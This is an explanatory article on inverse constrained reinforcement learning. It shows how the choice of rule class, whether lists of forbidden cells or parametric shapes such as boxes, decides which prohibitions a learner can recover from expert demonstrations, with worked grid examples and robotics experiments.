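# How the Choice of Rule Class Shapes Which Prohibitions a Learner Can Recover

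## What does it mean to learn a prohibition from behaviour?

Constraint inference is the task of working out what a rule forbids by watching someone who obeys it. The observer, usually a computer program, receives recordings of an expert (such as a driver merging onto a motorway or a person steering a robot around a room) and returns an estimate of the rule. Roboticists study the problem as a branch of control theory. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to collect reward, it is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, or ICRL.

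Learning prohibitions from behaviour is useful because people find many rules easier to follow than to write down. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of human drivers, who settle on an unspoken speed limit and a minimum gap to the next car according to traffic, weather and social norms. Few drivers could state that gap as a formula. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) describes most tasks as having the form "do this while not doing these other things". The "do this" part is often easy to program, and the paper aims to learn the prohibitions.

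Where nearly everyone obeys the rules, violations are too rare for a program to learn prohibitions by watching what gets punished. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), a paper on societies of software agents, gives this as the reason for learning norms from compliant agents instead. But compliant agents never do what is forbidden, so their behaviour always fits several possible rules, and which one a program learns depends partly on which rules its designers let it consider.

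### The decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decision-making. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function r(s, a) that scores taking action a in state s. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, an alternating sequence of states and actions. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of γᵗ, so later rewards count for less.

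A constrained MDP adds a cost function c(s, a), which scores how badly an action breaks the rule, and a threshold ε. The agent's problem is then to choose the policy π that does the following:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

Here E stands for the average over the randomness of the policy and the environment. In words, the agent earns as much as it can on average while keeping its average total cost within the threshold. (Control theorists often write "cost" for the thing the expert minimises, such as path length. In this terminology that is simply reward with the sign reversed, and "cost" always refers to the rule.)

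The threshold ε determines whether the constraint is hard or soft. Costs are normally zero or positive, so setting ε to 0 gives a hard constraint, under which the agent must never reach any state and action with a positive cost. A threshold above 0 gives a soft constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that a policy can satisfy a soft constraint even if it visits states and actions whose cost is far above the threshold, provided it does so rarely enough. Leaving discounting aside, an event with a cost of 10 that happens in one run out of a thousand adds only 0.01 to the average, well within a threshold of 0.1. That may be acceptable when the cost represents wear on a gearbox, but it is inappropriate when the cost represents harm to pedestrians.

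Much of the work on inference therefore concentrates on hard constraints, though the distinction between hard and soft constraints is less clear in practice. Anwar and colleagues aim for hard constraints, but their neural network outputs a degree of permission that never quite reaches 1. A threshold of exactly 0 would rule out every policy, so they use a very small positive threshold.

In the ordinary, forward problem, a designer knows the constraint c and looks for a good policy. In constraint inference, the learner has trajectories from an expert who has already solved the constrained problem, and tries to recover c from them.

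### The better path refused

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) infer prohibitions from the better trajectories that an expert did not take. They assume that the expert obeys every rule and does as well as possible within the rules, and that the learner knows the expert's objective and which movements are physically possible. The learner can then search for trajectories with the same start and goal that would have served that objective better than the expert's own. If any of these had been allowed, the expert would have taken it, so each must break at least one rule.

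Anwar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cartoon. An agent has to reach a goal quickly, and the quickest route crosses a lower bridge. The expert takes a longer route over an upper bridge because there is a lion on the lower one. The learner trains in a simulator without the lion, so it can't tell why the expert takes the longer route, but it can still conclude that the lower bridge should be avoided.

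Demonstrations provide two kinds of evidence, one much stronger than the other. In a world divided into cells, let O(z) = 1 if cell z is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. Along a demonstrated path, the O(z) sum to 0, so every cell on it is allowed. Along a better path that the expert rejected, they sum to at least 1, so at least one cell is forbidden, but the learner can't tell which. Chou and colleagues narrow the possibilities by changing a small part of a demonstration and keeping the rest fixed. If only one point has moved and the new path is better, the cell it moved to must be forbidden.

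A path that earns less reward than the expert's gives the learner no evidence of a prohibition, since the expert already had reason to skip it. Paths that earn the same reward are harder to interpret. Chou and colleagues count only strictly better paths as evidence. The informal account in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) also treats an equally rewarding path as breaking the rule if it does not overlap with the expert's, but the paper's formal lemma marks an action as violating only if it would have earned strictly more. The strict version seems right for demonstrations that record single trips, because an expert indifferent between two routes still has to pick one.

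### What the inference takes for granted

The argument fails if the learner does not know the reward. A driver who takes the long way round may be avoiding a closed road or may like the view. The survey by Liu and colleagues states that many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations, and that ICRL methods usually avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the learner can observe the reward. In the extreme case, where the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a detour is not evidence of a prohibition.

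Sometimes a learner can get the reward separately. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first learned a reward from recordings of people walking through an empty space, then used later recordings to detect a new obstacle. Other researchers have loosened the assumption that the reward is known. The method in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) estimates the expert's objective and the constraint together, given a parametric form for each, and *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) infers constraints when the rewards behind the demonstrations are unknown. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts experts into groups with different preferences and looks for the constraints that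 all of them share. This variety should help, because a shared dislike is a less plausible explanation when people who want different things all avoid the same spot.

Methods still commonly assume that the learner knows the reward. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) keeps this assumption in its main formulation but drops another old one, that the learner knows how the system moves. The method fits a model of the motion to the demonstrations and uses it to generate nearby paths that would have earned more reward. These paths serve as examples of forbidden behaviour without anyone having to carry them out.

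The expert must also be good at the task. If the expert's path may be longer than the best permitted one by a fraction δ, Chou and colleagues show that the learner can safely conclude that a path is forbidden only if it is shorter than the demonstrated length divided by 1 + δ. For example, if the expert walks four steps when a two-step path exists, the learner can infer that the shorter path is forbidden only if δ is below 1, meaning that the expert always takes fewer than twice as many steps as necessary.

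A less strict approach is to treat the expert as noisy. Scobee and Sastry assume that, when actions have deterministic effects, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to e^(βR), where R is its total reward and β measures how closely the expert optimises. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows its behaviour approaches the optimum. With β = 1 and a reward of −1 per step, a permitted two-step path is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as a four-step one. Taking the longer path once therefore suggests that the shorter one is prohibited, and taking it repeatedly is much stronger evidence.

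Finally, the expert must obey the rules. In Scobee and Sastry's method, a single demonstration that breaks a rule stops the learner from recovering that rule in full, because the learner discards any constraint that conflicts with the data.

### Rule classes and consistent sets

The rule class, or hypothesis class, is the set of all rules the learner can return, and someone chooses it before the learner sees any data. Scobee and Sastry include it explicitly in their optimisation as a "hypothesis space of possible constraints" made up of sets of state-action pairs. Zhang and colleagues use one procedure when the form of the constraint is known and only its parameters are missing, and another, with a neural network, when the form is unknown.

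The consistent set contains every rule in the class that fits all the demonstrations so far. The idea goes back to *Version Spaces*, in which Mitchell (1977) kept track of every rule compatible with the training examples and removed candidates as new examples contradicted them. A small experiment by Chou and colleagues shows how the set shrinks when the rules are prohibitions. On a grid of 25 cells, where any collection of cells might be forbidden, there are 2²⁵ candidate rules, about 33.6 million. Four demonstrations, used only as proof that the cells they cross are safe, reduced the number to 256. Also using the better paths that the expert refused reduced it to 3.

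The learner could not narrow the candidates to fewer than three rules. Those three differed on only two cells, and no task exists in which a better path crosses just one of them, so more demonstrations would not have helped. The correct rule was therefore not identifiable, meaning that no amount of data would single it out within its class.

Whether a learner can identify a rule depends as much on the class of rules it considers as on the rule itself. Suppose a car's cruise control offers every multiple of ten from 10 to 150 km/h, and a driver in a hurry on an empty road sets it to 100. If the class contains only upper speed limits, the limit must be 100, because 100 is allowed and 110 is not. If the class contains every possible list of forbidden settings, the demonstration still shows that every setting above 100 is forbidden, but any of the nine lower settings could be forbidden too, so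 2⁹, or 512, rules fit equally well. The learner can identify a single rule in the first case only because it assumes that speed rules are upper limits, and the demonstration can't confirm that assumption.

When several rules fit the behaviour, a common choice is the smallest constraint that explains it. This preference comes from the designer and errs towards permission, so a dangerous place that no expert was ever tempted to enter will not be prohibited. Yue and colleagues instead try to estimate a set of feasible cost functions, since they consider the exact constraint impossible to recover uniquely.

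### Reproducing, recovering, certifying

People may have different aims in learning a constraint. The least demanding is to reproduce the expert's behaviour, which basic ICRL does in a loop. The learner starts with no constraint and computes the best policy, which takes the direct route to the goal. The expert did not go that way, so the learner marks part of that route as forbidden and computes a new policy. It repeats these steps until the policy behaves like the expert. Success is fairly easy to measure. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues puts known constraints into simulated environments and scores a learner by how often its policy breaks them and how much reward it collects before the first violation.

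A learner can score well there without having found the rule. In the cruise-control example, all 512 lists produce a driver who does 100. Recovering the rule means getting the prohibition itself right, including in places the expert had no reason to go near. The difference shows when conditions change. In one set of grid-world tests in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, a program that only imitated the experts did exactly as well as the constraint learner until the dynamics of the environment changed, and then it behaved unsafely.

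Certifying a rule requires a guarantee about particular states. Chou and colleagues suppose that each cell in turn is safe and check whether any rule in the class still fits the data. If none does, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) applies the same standard to both safe and unsafe states. A state is guaranteed safe if every rule consistent with the data permits it, and guaranteed unsafe if every such rule forbids it. A learner can certify some states without recovering the rule, because the remaining rules may classify those states the same way but differ on others. The guarantee assumes that the true rule is in the class.

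### A grid with two forbidden cells

A small example lets us compare rule classes on identical evidence. It uses a grid with 5 columns and 3 rows, where (2,1) means column 2, row 1. The expert moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. Each move earns an undiscounted reward of −1. The true rule is a hard constraint that forbids entering (2,2) and (4,2). The learner knows the layout, the start and goal of each trip, the reward for each move, and that the expert is obedient and optimal, but it does not know the rule.

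It sees three demonstrations:

- A goes from (2,1) to (2,3) by way of column 1. This takes 4 moves, where the straight path would take 2.
- B goes from (4,1) to (4,3) by way of column 5, again in 4 moves instead of 2.
- C goes straight from (3,1) to (3,3) through (3,2), in 2 moves.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | A | A (goal) | C (goal) | B (goal) | B |
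| Row 2 | A | forbidden | C | forbidden | B |
| Row 1 | A | A (start) | C (start) | B (start) | B |

On trips A and B, the expert could also have gone around through column 3, which the rule allows and which takes the same 4 moves. A learner that treated equally short paths as forbidden would conclude that something in column 3 is off limits, and demonstration C would contradict it. A path therefore counts as refused only if it is strictly shorter than the one the expert took.

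## What can be recovered if the rule is only a list of forbidden states?

The rule class with the fewest assumptions divides the world into cells and allows any set of them to be forbidden, whether or not they touch or form a pattern. With G cells there are 2ᴳ possible lists of forbidden cells, so the 15-cell grid above has 32,768.

A list can describe any prohibition on places, down to the size of a cell. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) stresses the drawback that each cell is independent of the rest. If a list fits the demonstrations, it will still fit after adding a cell that no expert visited, because the longer list permits every demonstrated path and blocks every better path that the expert refused. So whatever the learner finds out about other cells, it can only guarantee the safety of cells that an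 expert has crossed.

### Sampling the refused paths

To prove that a cell is unsafe, the learner needs better paths that the expert turned down. On a small grid, a program can list them all. In continuous space there are infinitely many, and finding even one requires planning a trajectory that obeys the physics, reaches the goal and is better than the expert's.

In their 2018 paper, Chou and colleagues draw such trajectories with hit-and-run sampling, a general technique for picking random points from an irregularly shaped region. Here each point is a whole trajectory, and the region contains every physically possible trajectory that shares the demonstration's start and goal but scores better. The sampler begins at the demonstration and picks a random direction. It finds how far it can move along that line without leaving the region, jumps to a random point on that stretch, records the trajectory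 there and picks a new direction. After enough jumps, the samples cover the region evenly.

The difficulty of sampling trajectories depends on how the robot moves. If the motion is linear and the objective quadratic, the region to be sampled is an ellipsoid, and a quadratic equation gives the two points where each sampling line meets its boundary. For a car that travels at constant speed and can only steer, the region may consist of separate pieces, and the sampler has to find usable points by trial and error. On a 2017 laptop, drawing 300,000 trajectories for a simple point robot took 11.5 minutes, while drawing 10,000 for the car took two hours.

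The learner must then mark every cell as allowed or forbidden in a way that fits both the demonstrated and the sampled paths, which is an integer feasibility problem. A standard solver returns one list that fits, but millions of others may fit too, and finding them all could require searching the entire class. Chou and colleagues therefore test each cell separately to see whether it is guaranteed to be unsafe. This takes at most G runs of the solver, which can be done in parallel.

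The learner gains more from a path when the sampler varies only a short stretch of a demonstration, because the path then contains fewer doubtful cells. A path with ten doubtful cells excludes only the lists that permit all ten, which make up one list in 1,024, while a path with one doubtful cell excludes half the lists.

Demonstrations A and B on the small grid together cross ten cells. The other five, (2,2), (4,2) and the three cells of column 3, are in doubt, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible lists of forbidden cells. The only path shorter than A is the straight one through (2,2). Its other two cells are A's own start and goal, so (2,2) must be forbidden. The same argument applies to B, so (4,2) must be forbidden too. No shorter path for either trip passes through column 3, so each of its cells may be forbidden or not, and 2³ = 8 lists remain. All eight include (2,2) and (4,2), but only four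 include (3,2).

### Why only the outer shell is provable

More demonstrations would settle column 3, as it happens. For larger forbidden regions there is a limit that no number of demonstrations can overcome. Chou and colleagues prove that if a system moves at most a distance Δx in one time-step, every state that it is possible to learn as guaranteed unsafe lies within Δx of the edge of the unsafe set. In symbols, with A for the unsafe set and sd(x, A) for the distance from x to its edge, counted as negative inside, the learnable states are a subset of

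{ x in A : −Δx ≤ sd(x, A) ≤ 0 }

Suppose the states are cells, and every refused path through some cell z also crosses another cell not known to be safe. The learner could then call z safe and forbid all the other cells not known to be safe. Each refused path would still contain a forbidden cell, so this list fits the data, and the data don't prove z unsafe. Proving z unsafe therefore requires a refused path on which z is the only cell not already known to be safe. The robot on that path is in a safe cell one step before z, so z can be no deeper inside the unsafe set than the distance the robot travels in one step.

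If a robot moves at most half a metre per step, only the outer half metre of a square obstacle 3 metres wide can be proven forbidden. The inner square of 2 by 2 metres, which is 44% of the obstacle, can never be decided. The provable region gets thinner as the steps get shorter, and in continuous time it is only the boundary.

This may not matter much for the same robot. If it knows the whole shell, it has no way into the middle. But a robot with a longer stride could step over the shell, and the list doesn't prove that the middle is dangerous.

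The theorem gives an upper limit, and experts' objectives often keep learners well below it. When the expert minimises path length, the learner cannot recover the cells along a long straight wall, because entering the wall would only lengthen a path that runs beside it. Chou and colleagues saw this when they used 11 demonstrations by a point robot to recover a U-shaped obstacle, and the guaranteed unsafe cells covered much less than the true obstacle. The dynamics also limit recovery when only one sequence of controls leads from start to goal, because the learner then has no alternative path to compare with the demonstration.

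They did recover the whole U without error by adding a preference for the list, among those that fit, in which neighbouring cells agree most often. That is a reasonable guess about obstacles, but they say the result carries no guarantee. The three cells of column 3 show the danger, since a preference for smoothness would favour filling the gap between (2,2) and (4,2).

Even the guaranteed set depends on how well the cells fit the true unsafe set. If each cell lies wholly inside or wholly outside the unsafe set, and time is discrete, every cell that the method marks as guaranteed unsafe is unsafe. If a cell straddles the edge, the guarantee holds only for the unsafe set padded by the radius of the largest cell. Continuous motion can need much more padding, because a sampled path may cross a forbidden cell between two recorded points, and the method may then mark a safe cell as unsafe instead.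 For the steering-only car, the 2019 paper gives the necessary padding as 8.2 units on a map about 8 units across, so the theorem rules out almost no false markings there. The actual errors were far smaller, and consisted of two falsely marked blocks near one corner of the obstacle.

Cells can also represent ranges of a feature such as slope, instead of locations. In another experiment, a robot on hilly ground slipped wherever the slope reached 0.05. Chou and colleagues divided the range of slopes into about 30 bands and recovered the limit exactly from a single trajectory. A demonstration crosses many slopes, so it fills in much more of a list of slopes than of a list of locations. However, this approach required knowing beforehand that the prohibition depended on slope.

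### Ranking the lists by likelihood

Feasibility alone gives no reason to prefer one of the eight lists to another. Scobee and Sastry rank lists by how probable they make the demonstrations. They use the noisy expert of the previous section, whose chance of taking a trajectory ξ grows with its reward R(ξ). Under a list of prohibitions C,

P(ξ | C) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z(C) if C permits ξ, and 0 otherwise.

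Z(C) is the sum of e^(βR) over all the trajectories that C permits. C does not change the rewards of the demonstrations, so the most likely C is the one that minimizes Z(C) without blocking any demonstration. This C removes the largest share of an unconstrained agent's probable behavior.

Trip A illustrates this with β set to 1 and three routes: a straight one of two moves and two detours of equal length, one through column 1 and the other through column 3. With nothing forbidden, the column 1 detour has a probability of about 0.11. Forbidding (2,2) raises it to 0.5, and also forbidding any cell in column 3 raises it to 1.

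The likelihood therefore never falls when the learner forbids another unvisited cell. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of state-action pairs may be forbidden, forbidding everything the experts did not do always scores best. A robot under that rule could do only what is in its recordings. Given only A and B, a learner that maximizes likelihood alone would forbid all of column 3.

They consider three solutions. The first is to restrict the search to a library of plausible constraints. The second is to penalise constraints for their size, which requires comparing an exponential number of combinations. They adopt the third, which is to build the list one item at a time. The candidates are single states, single actions and single features of the environment. In each round, the algorithm calculates the share of expected trajectories that would include each candidate at least once. It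 discards candidates that conflict with a demonstration and adds the remaining candidate with the largest share to the list.

This greedy search does not always find the best combination, but after i rounds it has removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best set of i items would remove. This fraction is 75% after two rounds and never falls below 63%. The bound applies only to the probability removed, so a list can satisfy it and still contain the wrong cells.

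The search also has to stop before it forbids everything. Scobee and Sastry use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree, to measure the mismatch between the demonstrated trajectories and those expected under the current list. The algorithm stops without adding the next item if that item would reduce the divergence by no more than a chosen threshold, which was 0.1 in their main experiments.

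With little data, the threshold of 0.1 allows errors. After a single run of trip A and a ban on (2,2), the mismatch is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Also forbidding a cell in column 3 reduces the mismatch to zero. This gain is well above 0.1, so the algorithm would forbid a cell that the true rule permits. More runs would correct this, because an expert with two equally good detours should take each about half the time, and one trip through column 3 would show that all three of its cells are permitted.

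Scobee and Sastry found the same pattern in a 9-by-9 grid with hidden constraints on states, actions and features. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted behaviour matched the data closely, but many of the learned constraints were false. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the constraints the algorithm chose agreed with the true ones, but it still missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so an agent would hardly ever have made that move even if it were allowed, and its absence from the data was little evidence of a ban.

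Sixteen volunteers were recorded walking around a new obstacle on a floor divided into cells one foot square. The algorithm found the obstacle but left some of its cells off the list, because the cells it had already marked made those unlikely to be visited. It also listed three cells where there was nothing. A lower threshold could have filled in the rest of the obstacle, at the risk of marking more empty cells.

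### When actions have uncertain effects

The formula for P(ξ | C) is exact only if the result of each action is certain. If a gust can push a drone towards its goal, weighting whole trajectories by their reward treats the gust as something the pilot chose. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) instead weight each action by the average reward the expert can expect after taking it, given only what has happened so far. This approach, called maximum causal entropy, takes no more computation, to leading order, than the deterministic version.

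Uncertainty also changes what a prohibition can require, because an expert can't promise never to enter a cell into which it might slip. McPherson and colleagues use chance constraints, which ban any action whose probability of leading into cell x exceeds a limit ψ(x). A limit of 0 is an ordinary hard constraint and a limit of 1 is no constraint at all. Here too, likelihood pushes towards the strictest answer. The best-scoring ψ(x) is the lowest one that permits everything the expert did, so if the expert's riskiest action had a 10% chance of ending in x, the learner sets the limit at 10%, even if the expert would have accepted 20%. (A floor on ψ prevents the learner from banning every action in a neighbouring state.)

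The researchers tested the method on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where each move had a 0.1 chance of going in a random wrong direction. The first three items the algorithm chose raised the likelihood sharply, and by the fifth it had found the constraints in the area the demonstrations covered. The sixth was wrong because some true constraints lay outside that area, and the algorithm marked a cell on its edge instead. The test did not show whether the method can learn how much risk an expert tolerates, because they set every ψ to 0.25 in advance.

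### The size of the cells

Someone must also decide how finely to divide the world into states. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, studied this choice with a pendulum, whose state is its angle and speed of rotation. They used a 100-cell grid for the possible prohibitions and a second grid of 100 to 1,600 cells to approximate the pendulum's motion.

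A finer motion grid reproduced the pendulum's physics better, with little further gain above 900 cells, but it hardly improved the inference. With a suitable time-step, the true constraint ranked among the five most likely after nine demonstrations at every resolution. The coarsest grid failed when the time-step was 0.2 seconds, because the simulated pendulum often could not leave its cell within one step and appeared to stand still.

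In a grid of possible prohibitions, forbidding a larger cell rules out more trajectories and so explains more of the expert's odd behaviour. Stocking and colleagues warn that this makes cells of different sizes hard to compare, and they recommend using cells of equal size. A designer who merges two cells may therefore raise the merged cell's ranking without any new evidence.

They also give a way to say how confident the learner should be in the top candidate, assuming that there is at most one constraint. Let p be the probability of the constraint before seeing any data, and Φ the share of unconstrained trajectories that would cross the cell. If N demonstrations all avoid it, Bayes' rule gives

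P(constraint | data) = p / ( p + (1 − Φ)ᴺ (1 − p) )

Suppose p is 0.1 and N is 9. If 30% of unconstrained trajectories would cross a cell, the probability that the cell is forbidden rises from 10% to 73%. It rises to only 11% if 1% of them would cross it.

Fine grids become impractical as the number of dimensions grows. With ten divisions per dimension, a grid has 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six. For a four-dimensional model of a person standing up from a chair, Stocking and colleagues used only five divisions for each speed, which kept the total to 2,500 states. Five simulated demonstrations were enough for the two most likely cells to match the true constraint well. Chou and colleagues (2019) avoid this growth by describing the forbidden region as a shape with a few parameters.

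### The preference for the smallest list

Researchers often build the preference for the smallest constraint into the task. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes ICRL in general as a search for the minimal set of constraints that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. An exact search through the combinations is intractable, so researchers use greedy methods. They also score algorithms by this preference. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes four 7-by-7 grid maps to test how well an algorithm recovers "the exact least constraining constraint". An algorithm that returned a longer list would miss this target even if the list were consistent with the demonstrations.

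Preferring short lists makes sense because they leave a robot free to do more and are easier for a person to read. On the small grid, this preference also gives the right answer, since the smallest of the eight lists, (2,2) and (4,2), is the true rule.

But A and B do not establish that answer. If the true rule were a solid wall through (2,2), (3,2) and (4,2), the expert could make the same two trips by the same routes, and both would still be optimal. The learner would then return the same two cells and let a robot drive through (3,2).

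Sometimes the smallest list is not unique. In the 25-cell experiment by Chou and colleagues, three lists remained at the end, and they differed on two cells. At least one of the two had to be forbidden, so the three lists must have contained one cell, the other, or both. A learner that prefers the smallest list has to choose between the two lists that contain only one of these cells, and either choice treats a cell that may be forbidden as safe.

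An alternative is to keep all the lists and give each a probability. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) infer such a distribution over constraints in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, whereas earlier methods returned a single best estimate. They argue that a robot can then plan for several possible rules at once, or ask for the most informative demonstrations.

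Suppose the expert on the small grid always takes a shortest permitted route and chooses at random between equally short ones. Under the smallest list, trips A and B each had two equally short detours, so the chance of seeing both demonstrations was 1/4. Under each of the other seven lists, column 3 is blocked, so the chance was 1. If the designer assumes beforehand that all eight lists are equally probable, the smallest ends up with a probability of 1/29, or about 3%, although it is the true rule. If the designer instead assumes that each doubtful cell has a 10% chance of being forbidden, the same demonstrations give the smallest list a probability of 40%.

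In demonstration C, the expert walks straight up column 3 and crosses all three doubtful cells, which eliminates seven lists and leaves only the true one. If a solid wall had blocked the way, the same trip would have taken six moves instead of two, and (3,2) would have become guaranteed unsafe.

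## What do linear and geometric rules let a learner infer?

Suppose a learner on the small grid assumes that the forbidden cells form one solid rectangle. The grid contains only 90 rectangles, compared with 32,768 lists of cells. Demonstration A shows that (2,2) is forbidden and that (2,1), (2,3) and all of column 1 are allowed. Four rectangles fit this evidence, all starting at (2,2) and running along row 2 to end in column 2, 3, 4 or 5. Demonstration B then shows that (4,2) is forbidden and (5,2) is allowed, which leaves only the rectangle from (2,2) to (4,2).

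That rectangle contains (3,2), a cell that neither expert and neither refused path crossed. The learner forbids it only because a solid rectangle that covers two cells must also cover everything between them. But the true rule permits (3,2), and the expert walks through it in demonstration C. The evidence from A and B is correct and the deduction is valid, so the error comes entirely from the choice of rule class.

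The same assumption lets the learner correctly infer that (3,1) and (3,3) are safe. A learner that considered every list of cells could not infer this from A and B. If C is added later, no rectangle fits all three demonstrations, so the designer at least finds out that the assumption was false.

### Fitting a shape to the evidence

*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) turns this kind of inference into a general method. It describes a rule by a few numbers, θ, such as the positions of a rectangle's four sides. A known function g(x, θ) is positive if the rule with parameters θ forbids x, and zero or negative if it permits x. Here x can be a location, a speed, an angle or anything else the learner can calculate from a trajectory.

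The learner samples refused paths with the hit-and-run technique from the previous section, and then looks for a θ that meets two conditions:

g(x, θ) ≤ 0 for every x on every demonstration

g(x, θ) > 0 for at least one x on every refused path

A learner with a grid has to meet the same conditions but has many more unknowns. A box in six dimensions has 12 faces and so 12 unknowns, compared with the million cells of a six-dimensional grid.

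A forbidden region may be a polytope, a shape with flat faces such as a box. A point x lies inside it if Hx ≤ h, where each row of the matrix H, with the matching entry of the vector h, describes one face. Every demonstrated state must lie outside the region, which means beyond at least one face. Every refused path must have at least one state inside the region. The learner doesn't know in advance which face each demonstrated state is beyond, or which state on each refused path is inside.

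Chou and colleagues handle these choices with a mixed-integer program, a standard type of problem in which some unknowns are ordinary numbers and others can only be 0 or 1. The 0-or-1 unknowns, written b, act as switches:

for each demonstrated state x: Hₙx > hₙ − M(1 − bₙ) for every face n, with Σₙ bₙ ≥ 1

for each refused path: Hxᵢ ≤ h + M(1 − bᵢ) for every state xᵢ on it, with Σᵢ bᵢ ≥ 1

M is a very large number. If a switch is 1, the term with M disappears and θ has to satisfy the inequality. If the switch is 0, the term with M makes the inequality hold for any θ. The sums require at least one switch to be 1, and the solver chooses which.

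The program is practical as long as H and h are affine in θ. It extends to unions of polytopes, and a different kind of solver can handle curved convex shapes. However, the number of switches grows with the number of trajectories, which Chou and colleagues list as a shortcoming. In their experiments, they drew up to 250,000 refused paths for each segment of a demonstration and passed at most 500 of them to the solver.

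### Safe, unsafe or unsure

As with lists of cells, the solver's answer may be one of many that fit. Let F be the consistent set, here the set of all θ that meet both conditions. The guaranteed unsafe and guaranteed safe sets are then intersections over F:

G(unsafe) = ⋂ over θ in F of { x : g(x, θ) > 0 }

G(safe) = ⋂ over θ in F of { x : g(x, θ) ≤ 0 }

The learner tests x the same way it tested single cells. It requires x to be safe and runs the solver again. If there is no solution, x is guaranteed unsafe. It then requires x to be unsafe, and if there is no solution, x is guaranteed safe. If both versions have solutions, the answer is "unsure". After demonstration A alone, a learner that assumes one rectangle would classify 11 of the 15 cells as safe, though A visits only five. It would classify (2,2) as unsafe and be unsure about the other three cells in row 2.

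These answers are never wrong if the class contains the true rule and the system moves in discrete steps. The true θ fits all the data, so it belongs to F, and if every member of F forbids a state, the true rule does too. On the small grid, no single rectangle describes the true rule, so F does not contain it and the proof fails.

A learner can't check every point in a continuous space one by one, so Chou and colleagues also solve for the largest cube around a given point in which every state gets the same answer. There is a quicker method if the forbidden region is a single box. The overlap of any number of boxes is itself a box, so the guaranteed unsafe set is a box too, and a binary search can locate each of its faces. If two points are guaranteed unsafe, the whole box that has them at opposite corners is therefore unsafe as well, which is how the learner on the small grid came to forbid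 (3,2).

Assuming a shape can also let a learner prove that states inside an obstacle are forbidden, whereas a list of states lets it prove this only for the outer shell. With a parametric class, the learner can prove that a state is forbidden if every rule that forbids the shell also forbids that state. For example, any box that contains the shell of a square obstacle also contains its middle. But if experts stayed outside a walled courtyard with a safe interior, the learner would see the same evidence and forbid the courtyard too.

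### An arm, a quadrotor and a pushed block

The experiments involve rules with up to six dimensions. In the first, a robot arm with seven joints carried a cup to a person. It had to keep its hand inside a box of permitted positions and angles so that it wouldn't spill the drink or come too close. In one version, a computer generated the demonstrations, and two of the three angles could vary by only 1.5 degrees. In a second version, a person moved the arm in virtual reality. Because people are not perfectly efficient, the learner counted a path as refused only if its score was more than 10% better than the demonstration's.

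The quadrotor had to limit how fast it rotated about each of three axes. In the third task, a simulated arm pushed a block around a forbidden rectangle on a table. The learner had no equations for the block's motion and had to run a simulator for every candidate path, which is why sampling took so long.

| Task | Demonstrations | Unknown limits | Time to sample refused paths | Time to solve | Errors in the guaranteed sets |
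|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, generated demonstrations | 7 | 12 | 12.5 minutes | about 2 seconds | none |
| Arm, human demonstrations | 5 | 12 | 9 minutes | about 2 seconds | unsafe set slightly too large |
| Quadrotor | 2 | 6 | 8.5 minutes | 12 seconds | none |
| Pushed block | 2 | 4 | 2 hours per demonstration | about 1 second | none |

For comparison, Chou and colleagues trained neural networks on the same safe and refused paths. The networks were less accurate on all three tasks, although they had 70,000 trajectories for the generated arm demonstrations and 30,000 for the quadrotor. On the arm, a network's accuracy could fall when it received another demonstration, because training finds a single rule that fits approximately and a new demonstration can change which one. With the pushed block, the network had trouble representing the fact that a refused path need contain only one unsafe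 state. (Zhang and colleagues compared parametric and neural recovery again in 2026, as a later section describes.)

These results favor the parametric learner less strongly than they seem to. The true rule was a box in all three tasks, so the tests show that the method can find a box quickly, but not how often real prohibitions are boxes. In a two-dimensional test with a diagonal obstacle, where boxes are a poor fit, the network did about as well as the parametric learner. The comparison also scored the networks only on states where the parametric learner was sure.

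The researchers had also chosen demonstrations that were informative about the constraint. Six of these were enough to recover a U-shaped obstacle made of three boxes. When they drew 35 starts and goals at random, many trips never came near the obstacle, and the guaranteed sets grew more slowly. On the original U, the older grid method made no mistakes but covered much less of the map because it does not generalize beyond the observed paths.

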